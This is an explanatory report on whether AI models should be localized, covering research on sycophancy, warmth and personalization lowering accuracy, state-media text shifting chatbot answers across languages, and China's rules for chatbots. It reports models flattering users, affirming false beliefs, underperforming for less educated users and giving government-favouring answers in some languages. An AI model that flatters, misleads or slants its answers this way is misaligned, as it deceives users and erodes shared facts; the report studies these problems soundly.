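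*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people to complete a series of tasks, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved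 accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. Users found an even more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

This suggests that people can discount flattery and use the information that comes with it. But a chatbot that has learned to repeat a community's false belief gives its users no information to correct the belief with. Step 2 is therefore true in a weaker form than critics of local alignment sometimes suggest. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, though how much varies a great deal, and they don't generally want an adviser that misleads them.

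### What adapting to a user does to accuracy

Most people on both sides of the debate would let an AI change its tone from place to place, but even a change in tone can affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on chatbot answers they had rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then asked questions with checkable answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

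When the researchers instead trained three of the models on cold, neutral rewrites, those models did about as well as before or better, so training itself was not the cause. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the damage. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports a similar problem with instructions. Asking a model to adjust only its presentation for a high-school student or someone with a PhD affected the quality of its answers on two of three sets of questions.

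Telling a model about its user has a more direct effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with an invented person, and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely avoid it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

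A user's history can also distort answers to factual questions. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers. Each student asked a teacher about facts it didn't know. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a history of conversations with the user than when it had none. No people took part, and all the models were small by current standards.

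Some models adapt their answers to the user without being instructed to. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real conversations from 1,396 people and added to the end of each a question whose right answer didn't depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. In some subject areas, Llama 3's and Qwen 3's answers to at least half of the questions varied with traits such as the person's age, religion or home region. The researchers measured consistency instead of correctness, and they had picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so these figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. In an earlier study that measured answer quality, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), models did worse for users described as less educated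 or less fluent in English. Being foreign mattered much less for educated users.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individual users, and adapting a model to a whole country could do more or less harm. Some models hardly changed when given a user's profile, so localization seems to risk errors without making them inevitable. A developer who localizes a model has reason to retest its factual answers, even after changing only its tone.

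### Disagreement needs common facts

A second argument is that people need shared facts to govern themselves together. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished factual truths, about events and who did what, from opinions about what they mean. She wrote, "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed." People with different interests can form different opinions about the same event, and politics consists largely of arguing about those opinions. But unless people agree on what happened, they aren't arguing about the same thing.

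Arendt illustrated the distinction with a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War. When asked whom future historians would blame for the war, he said he didn't know, but they would certainly not say that Belgium invaded Germany. French and German historians can therefore disagree about blame, provided they agree that Germany invaded Belgium.

Facts of this kind are also easy to lose, because we depend on witnesses and records to know them. If every copy of a theorem disappeared, mathematicians could prove it again, but nobody could work out from first principles that a particular man had been at a particular meeting. Arendt also thought that free countries can get rid of unwelcome facts without banning them, by treating them as opinions. A chatbot would do this if it described a well-documented massacre as something that "one community believes".

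Local AIs could make such problems worse. Suppose two countries are negotiating over a dam on a shared river. If officials on one side read in their AI's answers that the flow has fallen by a third, and officials on the other side read in theirs that it hasn't fallen, they can't bargain over how to share the loss until they agree that there is one. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a related problem within a country. A model that agrees with every user can look pluralistic to a researcher who combines its answers, although each user hears only their own view. Gessen, in *Lies and the Law*, applies Arendt's argument to the United States, where one side defends factual truth and the other attacks it, but both treat it as an opinion.

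Arendt's argument doesn't establish a worldwide standard on its own, because a shared false belief also gives people something in common to argue about. A country could in principle debate on the basis of an invented history. But countries also have to settle questions with each other about rivers, epidemics and wars, so they need some facts in common across borders. And people within a country rarely all agree about its past. People who saw the army shoot their neighbours live among others who deny it, and an AI that adopts the majority's account excludes the witnesses from the debate.

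### Kazeev and Phan's floor

Kazeev and Phan made the fullest recent case for a common standard in a 2026 workshop paper. They want AI to match what people say they want when they think about it, rather than what people reward in the moment. An international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, provides evidence of what people say they want. When asked what they expect from AI, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

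Their proposal has the form of a constrained optimization problem. Among the possible answers *y*, the model should choose the most competent one that meets three conditions:

$$\max_{y}\ \text{competence}(y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ being accurate, honest and lawful}$$

For each of the four requirements, Kazeev and Phan name something other than approval that a developer can check it against:

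| Requirement | Role | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Objective | Whether the advice works, such as whether a patient recovers |
| Accuracy | Constraint | How well the model's claims and forecasts match events |
| Honesty | Constraint | Whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities |
| Lawfulness | Constraint | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike |

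The difference between an objective and a constraint matters most for well-meant lies. A model rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to exaggerate a drug's benefits so that patients would keep taking it. If honesty were one goal among several, a large enough health benefit could outweigh it. If honesty is a constraint, the model may not lie, however large the benefit. If no answer meets all three conditions, the model declines.

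Kazeev and Phan accept some compromise in how strictly to apply a single factual standard. They would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch, because companies would abandon a model that refused, but they would not let it invent a customer's testimonial. They also consider a law that makes a model omit something less serious than one that makes it assert a falsehood.

They then sort local differences into three tiers. The first is surface form, such as language, formality and holidays. The second is legitimate value tradeoffs, such as economic growth against conservation, where no outside check can show that one side is right and a model can adopt either side without falling below the floor. For these tradeoffs, they recommend showing the range of reasonable views. The third is values that fall below the floor, which a model should not adopt however popular they are.

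They cite surveys to show that the third tier is large. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. In a European Union survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

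Only the figure on bribery measures approval. The other two measure what people think happens, and those people may well be right. An accurate AI would have to tell a job-seeker in Beirut that connections matter. Kazeev and Phan mainly worry that the AI would then help the job-seeker use them. Each person who uses connections has a good reason to, but together they keep the system going, and an AI that wrote fluent requests for favours would entrench it. This is a serious argument, but it is about corruption rather than facts. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the floor serves the user, because a job-seeker whose AI refuses to help may lose the job to someone who used connections.

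Kazeev and Phan also answer the objection that companies will always build what users reward, replying that companies treat sycophancy as a defect to fix. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, which supports this reply.

Another objection is that majorities have a democratic right to shape the AI they use. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair procedure can still produce a bad norm, and that "aligned to preferences" in practice means aligned to whichever raters a company could afford to hire. Their first point is stronger for facts, which no vote can change, than for values. Better sampling of raters could fix the problem raised in the second.

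### Is the floor itself a local standard?

Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness don't depend on what a population prefers. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by whether the model's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. Critics say these four are a package of modern Western ideals. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that each standard should be judged by how it works, not by where it came from.

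This can't be enough, because other standards have the same feature. A religious authority could require every answer to be consistent with scripture. Examiners could check answers against that fixed text, and no opinion poll would change the result. Kazeev and Phan would not want that requirement in the floor, so they need a further reason for choosing their four items.

Kazeev and Phan discuss coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They argue that we needn't work out what that would be, because their four items help with almost any goal. They compare these items to the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people want whatever else they want.

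A single factual standard works well for accuracy. Even a religious authority needs to know whether the temple roof is sound. Believers may think some things matter more than accuracy, but they rarely have a use for an AI that is wrong. A single standard also works for competence, although someone has to choose which outcome to measure. A school can aim to produce high earners or loyal citizens, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user or treat it as a legitimate value tradeoff.

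Honesty is more open to cultural dispute. In some places, families ask doctors not to tell a dying relative the diagnosis because they consider telling cruel. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty forbids answers that are "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval, yet they would give a model the same freedom as an honest doctor to decide what to stress and when to say it. It isn't clear whether that rule or that freedom covers a family's request for silence. But the dispute is only about when to share a true belief about the illness, and neither side needs the AI to hold a false one.

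Lawfulness is the weakest of the four. It has an outside check, since researchers can measure whether officials apply rules uniformly. Predictable rules also help most people make plans, but they don't help everyone. In the 1850s, American law required people to return those who had escaped from slavery, and applying that law more predictably would have made it worse for the people it targeted. A false map would have harmed them as surely as it would harm anyone else.

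### When the law conflicts with other values

Kazeev and Phan recognise that some laws are unjust, and say that respect for the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute. But their floor then gives less guidance than they want. They object to an AI that accommodates hostility to gay people where most people share it, and they note that same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries. A government could enforce such a law uniformly. The accuracy constraint would stop a model from making false claims about gay people's health or behaviour, but it would not determine whether the law is wrong.

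Caste raises the same difficulty. Kazeev and Phan say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But a family can ask for help finding a bride from its own caste without asking the AI to say anything false or break any law. To rule out such requests, Kazeev and Phan would also need a commitment to equal treatment. That is a moral value, and by their own test no outside benchmark makes one side of the dispute right.

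A common factual standard works better against corporal punishment, which is lawful in the home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Parents who hit their children usually say it helps them grow up well. Evidence that it harms children's development and mental health is therefore a reason against it given the parents' own goal, and competent advice would steer them away from it. This is the original argument from users' goals, and it applies only where a practice depends on a mistake about its effects. Where people understand the effects and still approve, a common factual standard doesn't resolve the disagreement. Someone can therefore accept one factual standard everywhere without accepting Kazeev and Phan's view of which values an AI should refuse to adopt.

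### True answers that still take sides

An accuracy floor rules out false statements but barely limits which true ones a model makes. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) show in *Poli-Bias* how much uneven treatment it can still allow. They wrote scenarios in which one country commits an act such as a war crime against another, then swapped the two countries' names and changed nothing else. They gave 5,600 such pairs to seven openly available models, asking each to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or defend one side. Another language model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

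All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional countries or pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The differences tied to particular countries were mostly in word choice and in who got the blame. A model might call an action a "security operation" when one country did it and an "invasion" when another did. Because the scenarios were invented and set in the future, a model could treat the two sides differently without getting any real event wrong, so a test of factual accuracy could miss the bias.

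Kazeev and Phan's honesty constraint might catch some of this, since it forbids strategic omission. But it applies when a model leaves things out to win approval, and a lopsided habit learned from training text needn't serve that purpose. A common standard therefore needs to require consistency as well as accuracy, so that a model describes the same act in the same way whoever commits it. Developers can test this by swapping the names of the two armies and checking that the model uses the same term for both, without first deciding whether "invasion" or "security operation" is the better term.

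### Can a model's makers be trusted to know the facts?

AI companies make mistakes when they apply a standard of accuracy, and if one company's model serves the whole world, its errors spread everywhere at once. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with their reasons, revise it openly, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They think existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already provide much of what this requires. But they point out that tests of legal knowledge draw heavily on American law, so a developer who relied on them could mistake an American default for a universal fact.

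For some questions, the developer doesn't need to know the answer in advance. A model can forecast an event and receive a score once the event has happened or failed to happen. Under the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, a model that gives an event probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

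$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If the chance of a drought is 70%, for instance, a model that says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that claims certainty to please an anxious government has 0.30. Neither the company nor the government can improve the score by preferring a different answer. Kazeev and Phan recommend measures of this kind because raters can be flattered and outcomes can't.

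Forecasting scores don't help establish how many people died in a massacre that nobody investigated, because no later event will reveal the number. On such questions a developer has to rely on witnesses, archives and historians, and may choose badly. A health ministry or a national AI company may choose just as badly, and may have more reason to distort the answer. The risk of error is a reason for models to express uncertainty and for outsiders to check them, but it doesn't justify giving each country the answer it prefers.

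Arendt's essay gives a better reason for caution. She thought that erasing a fact such as the invasion of Belgium would take "a power monopoly over the entire civilized world". A single AI company that answered everyone's questions would come closer to that monopoly than a hundred local ones. But many developers can apply the same standard without sharing an owner. Laboratories in rival countries can catch each other's mistakes about a boiling point because they are all trying to measure the same thing.

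## Do models already describe the world differently in different languages?

People in different countries can get different accounts of the world from a chatbot even if its maker never builds national versions. The same model often answers a political question differently in Chinese and in English, even with no other information about the user. Waight, Yang and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation so far in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They argue that a government that controls its country's media also influences chatbots built abroad, because AI companies train models on internet text, which includes what the government told its media to print. They support this with six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries.

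### State text in the training data

China's Publicity Department sometimes sends newspapers a script, which they print as ordinary news. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both kinds state-coordinated media, meaning text that a government has scripted or selected for distribution. They then searched for this text in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models.

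Web pages contain adverts and menus, so the researchers did not look for exact copies. They counted how often each run of five words appeared in a document, and compared two documents *a* and *b* by

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where *a_i* is the number of times run *i* appears in *a*. Two documents with no run in common score 0, and identical ones score 1. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source.

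About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, 12 times as many as matched Chinese-language Wikipedia by the same method. The share rose to between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword, among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a company that blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

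Commercial training data is secret, so the researchers tested the models directly. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models had trained on the phrases, probably many times. But a model that can complete a party slogan may still criticise the party when asked about it.

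### What training on state text does

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pre-trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one version on scripted news, one on unscripted news from state-controlled papers covering similar topics and dates, and one on other Chinese web pages. They then trained all the versions to answer questions, using the same English-language data. They asked each version, in Chinese, 144 political questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

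After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80% of the comparisons, when it would have won about half if the extra text had made no difference. The other two collections also moved the answers in the government's favour, but by less, so Chinese text in general does not account for the whole effect. Training on scripted news also affected answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a smaller extent, Korean. These languages share progressively fewer written units with simplified Chinese, which may explain why the language of a question matters, since the model draws more heavily on what it learned from Chinese text when the question is in Chinese.

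One of Nature's reviewers objected that a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda will naturally imitate it, whereas companies mix state text with neutral and critical material. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of what CulturaX contains about Chinese leaders and institutions, but accepted that they could not reproduce a company's training. The state text also came late in training, and models tend to be more sensitive to text they processed recently. The experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but it does not measure how much state text has changed ChatGPT's answers.

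### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers next put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language, so that nine raters could compare the two without knowing which language each was originally in. For questions about China, the raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.

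When a language model judged the answers, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Even if every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable than its English counterpart, careful raters could still rate it as more favourable every time.

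Because researchers' questions may differ from what people really ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 real Chinese-language ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. In a sample of real political prompts in Chinese, half were requests for ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were requests for information or opinions. Some users may therefore pass on a slanted answer as their own writing.

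### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap in Chinese, a similar gap should appear in other countries with controlled media. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, such as Uzbekistan and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They left out languages such as Spanish, whose text comes from many countries. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

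In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the freest countries, the two were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were more critical. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets in free countries respond to a demand for negative news.

The pattern largely disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more positive about all politics in Uzbek. But in languages from countries with less press freedom, answers about China were somewhat more favourable than in English.

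### How the six studies fit together

Each result has other possible explanations, and the researchers rely on the other studies to make those less likely:

| Result | What else could explain it | Evidence against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State text is in an open training set | Companies might filter it out of their own data | Commercial models complete state phrases from memory |
| Models complete state phrases | They might memorise the words without any effect on their opinions | Extra training on state text changed Llama 2's answers |
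| Llama 2's answers changed | A small model received a concentrated dose at the end of training | Commercial models are also more favourable to China in Chinese |
| Commercial models favour China in Chinese | Chinese writers might be more positive about their country without any state control | Scripted news changed Llama 2 more than other Chinese text did, and the gap varies with press freedom elsewhere |
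| The gap varies with press freedom | Countries with less press freedom differ in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online | The China studies trace one route from state text to answers |

Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media best explains all six results together. Their conclusion is reasonable but not proven. The decisive experiment would be to train two copies of a commercial model, one with state text and one without, which only the companies can do.

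The studies also do not show how much of the effect comes from censorship. Governments that script news usually delete criticism too, and either practice would make the available text more favourable to them. The training experiment added scripted articles, but it could not test the effect of removing critical ones. If missing criticism causes much of the gap, a company could filter out every scripted article and still have a model that favours the government.

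### What happened with newer models

Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers repeated three of the studies with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and published the results on a companion website. All nine models in *Model Audit* gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, because only the newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it.

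The relationship with press freedom also held. *Cross-National Audit* compares each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, where a higher score means a freer press, with the share of answers that were more favourable in the country's own language than in English. For the newer models, it reports a correlation of −0.89, meaning such answers were less common in countries with a freer press. This is a strong relationship, but correlations between country averages are usually stronger than correlations between individual answers. The replication also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of them.

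DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows why a small language gap can be misleading. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, but this is because its English answers were also very favourable, and described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

*Cross-Model Audit* compares models by fitting the same kind of formula that feedback training uses to turn raters' choices into scores. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China are about 40 times the average model's, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 98% of comparisons with an average model. A developer could therefore remove a language gap by making a model equally slanted in every language.

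### Is China a democracy?

In the training experiment, the researchers asked Llama 2 in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, it answered that China is an autocratic country whose power is concentrated in the central government. After extra training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered, "China is a democratic country."

Much of the apparent factual disagreement between the two answers is about what "democratic" means. Chinese voters cannot replace the Communist Party at an election, and they do not elect the president directly. In 2023 the National People's Congress gave Xi a third term by 2,952 votes to none. China's government does not deny this. It says its system is democratic because it consults the people and serves their interests, and it calls this "whole-process people's democracy".

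*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) points out that speakers of two languages may seem to disagree only because words treated as translations of each other have different meanings. If many Chinese speakers use *minzhu*, the usual translation of "democracy", for a government that serves the people, a model can either follow that usage or apply one concept of democracy in every language. But state media influences how people use the word, so a model that follows ordinary usage in China may partly be following the government's.

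A more favourable answer is not always less accurate either. The original model's explanation was poor, since France also has a strong central government and is not an autocracy. But the version trained on unscripted state news wrongly said that China's system includes "the separation of the party and government", when in fact the party directs the government. The experiment's judge rated only which answer was more favourable, so its scores do not distinguish an unusual definition from a false statement.

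### The same mechanism can carry useful information

Waight and colleagues also tested childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries publish widely in standard wording. They collected the recommended ages for 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries. Without naming the country, they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in its main language how old a child should be for each dose.

The models gave the American age in 65% to 78% of cases. This was often correct, because many countries recommend the same ages. But where the local age differed, the models gave the American one 51% to 69% of the time.

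GPT-4o gave local information more often when most of a language's speakers lived in one country. Where the local and American ages differed, it gave the local age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17% of the time if 98% did. So a government's text can help a model answer local questions correctly, but even in the best case GPT-4o usually gave the wrong age. Language is also a poor guide to location, since a parent who asks in Spanish could live in Madrid or Lima. It would be safer for the model to ask which country the child lives in.

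A health ministry and a publicity department can both influence a model by publishing large amounts of consistent text. But a ministry's recommendation sets the official age for a vaccine, while a publicity department's claim that courts are fair doesn't make them fair. A company that removed all government text from its training data would lose many place-dependent facts along with the propaganda.

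### Wars, borders and history

Tests on other subjects also find differences between languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Half of the statements favoured Russia's side and half favoured Ukraine's. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian side from average agreement with the Russian side:

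$$\text{balance} = \overline{\text{agreement}}_{\text{Russian side}} - \overline{\text{agreement}}_{\text{Ukrainian side}}$$

The balance can range from −100 to 100, and a negative number means the models leaned towards Ukraine. They did so in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70) than in Swedish (−54), Russian (−45) or Mandarin (−43). When Chupilkin grouped the languages by country, the answers leaned less towards Ukraine for countries where more people view Russia favourably, with a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries.

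Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may explain the pattern, but did not trace any. If Russian propaganda were the whole explanation, the balance would probably favour Russia most in Russian, but it favoured Russia slightly more in Mandarin. The most extreme balance, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Russia has military ties there, but models also have little Sango text to learn from. A model that understands a statement poorly may give a middling score to both sides, which moves the balance towards zero. Poor understanding would not explain the Mandarin result, because models have plenty of Mandarin text to learn from.

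Most of Chupilkin's statements concern judgements, such as whether sanctions against Russia are justified. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, also measured attitudes, but they asked four models to write longer texts (letters, reports and stories) about 60 political issues. On issues about China, the share of entirely positive texts rose from 6% in English to 22% in Chinese for GPT-4o-mini, and from 11% to 30% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Neutral or balanced texts were still the most common kind for every model in both languages.

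Some of this increase may have little to do with China. GPT-4o-mini also wrote entirely positive texts about American issues more often in Chinese (19%) than in English (10%). But the list of American issues came from Chinese news coverage and included subjects that also involve China, such as panda diplomacy, which weakens the comparison. In the Nature study, using Chinese made almost no difference on the control questions, which is better evidence that the language does not make every answer more positive.

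Other tests find factual differences. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) checked older chatbots' answers about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. Google's Bard, which Gemini has since replaced, was almost twice as likely to give an inaccurate answer in Russian as in Ukrainian or English. Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed with the researchers' account only about half the time. Chupilkin also cites a 2025 article by Steinert and Kazenwadel on how a user's language affects ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths. The article compares Arabic with Hebrew and Turkish with Kurdish.

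*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) used questions about disputed territories, written in English and in the two claimants' languages, and compared the answers with the country that controls each territory. GPT-4o's two consistency scores improved by 15% and 19.6% when it was given relevant documents and made to weigh their arguments before answering, compared with when it was given only the documents. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from how a model uses evidence, not only from what its training text contained.

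### Differences that no government caused

Models are also inconsistent across languages on questions that no government has much reason to influence. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four open models ordinary factual questions repeatedly and found that their answers varied systematically between languages. A fact may appear often in a model's German training data but rarely in its Bulgarian data, and the model may fail to use it when answering in Bulgarian.

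Switzerland is a useful test because speakers of its four national languages share one government. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions. Llama voted yes 94% of the time in Italian and 54% in French. Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages on only half of the questions. State media is unlikely to explain such large differences within one democracy, so researchers should not assume it explains every difference elsewhere.

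GPT-5.4, by contrast, gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, and Claude on 93.8%. Strong models can be consistent, at least on questions like these. But in the researchers' replication of the Nature study, GPT-5.4 favoured China more in Chinese than in English. Better general language ability may remove accidental differences between languages but leave those that come from slanted training text.

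Even a clear difference between languages may be small compared with other differences in a model's answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) told models to answer from various ideological positions in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved their answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, but usually left the ideologies in the same order. The study treats these shifts as a measurement problem, not proof that models reason according to each language's culture.

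### Are English answers a fair baseline?

English answers can be slanted too, which is easy to miss because many of these studies measure how far an answer departs from its English counterpart. Lim and Röttger found that English prompts produced writing more favourable to the United States and more critical of China, while Chinese prompts did the opposite. Loaiza (2025) found that models generally underestimate press freedom compared with a human benchmark, but that five out of six rated their home country more favourably than this pattern would predict. In the vaccine test, models commonly defaulted to the American schedule, which was wrong for many of the countries.

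A difference between two answers cannot show which one is wrong. If a model praises a government in Turkmen and criticises it in English, the Turkmen answer may be too kind, the English one too harsh, or both. In the comparison of 37 countries, if the answers in every national language were perfectly balanced but English-language journalists were unfairly harsh about countries without a free press, the researchers would still find that less press freedom went with more favourable answers in the national language than in English.

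Waight and colleagues tested whether a slant in English explained the pattern by repeating the comparison on 30% of their questions, with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. Spanish is only a partial check, since journalists writing in Spanish could have the same slant. Chinese is a harder test of their theory, because China's state media often defends other authoritarian governments, which should narrow the gap. The pattern held for all four models with Spanish and for all but Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. So a slant in English is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although it may affect the size of the gap.

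English is therefore a useful reference point for detecting differences, but a poor standard of accuracy. For factual questions, researchers can check the answers against evidence instead. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does this with claims such as which countries share a border. It starts with the claims that a model judges correctly in English, and measures how many it still judges correctly in another language:

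$$\text{consistency} = 1 - P(\text{wrong in the other language} \mid \text{right in English})$$

This avoids rewarding a model for making the same mistake in both languages. But it leaves out claims that a model gets right in Croatian and wrong in English, which is where local knowledge would show up. To find out whether a language adds information, researchers would also need to calculate the score in the other direction.

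When the evidence is disputed, researchers can compare languages whose speakers have a stake in the question with languages whose speakers do not. *Same question, different history* (2026) makes this comparison for 21 disputes over who deserves credit for an achievement, in 12 languages. One dispute is over movable type, where Korea's claimant is Choe Yun-ui. If a model names Choe more often in Korean than in English, the reason may be that English sources neglect him. If it also names him more often in Korean than in several languages with no claimant of their own, the Korean text is a more likely cause.

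## Which approach gives governments more control over what AI says?

State media can slant a chatbot's answers even if nobody at the AI company intends it. A government that wants more dependable control has to pressure the companies. It can make the versions used in its territory follow the official line, as China does, and people who oppose local alignment tend to have China in mind. It can also announce a standard of truth and penalise companies whose models depart from it. Critics accuse the United States of starting to do this, and it is the example that opponents of a single factual standard tend to have in mind.

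### What China asks of its chatbots

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim rules since August 2023. The rules require content to reflect core socialist values and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. They also require companies to make output more accurate and reliable, but they don't specify which requirement takes priority when an accurate answer would damage the country's image.

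Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, each company keeps a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The company keeps another list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and image, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The model therefore has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject altogether.

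DeepSeek's models behave much as one would expect under such a standard. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) was published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on what Meta may remove from its platforms. For the paper, researchers asked ten models whether various authorities had done a good job, whether users should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. When asked about China, DeepSeek-V3 gave a clear answer all 60 times and favoured the authorities every time. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Chinese authorities in 84% of its clear answers, compared with 2% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it doesn't favour governments in general.

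The Board ran these models on Google's cloud service with the optional content filters switched off, so the slant is in the models themselves and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's own app. If a company in another country builds a product on one of these models, that product may have the same slant.

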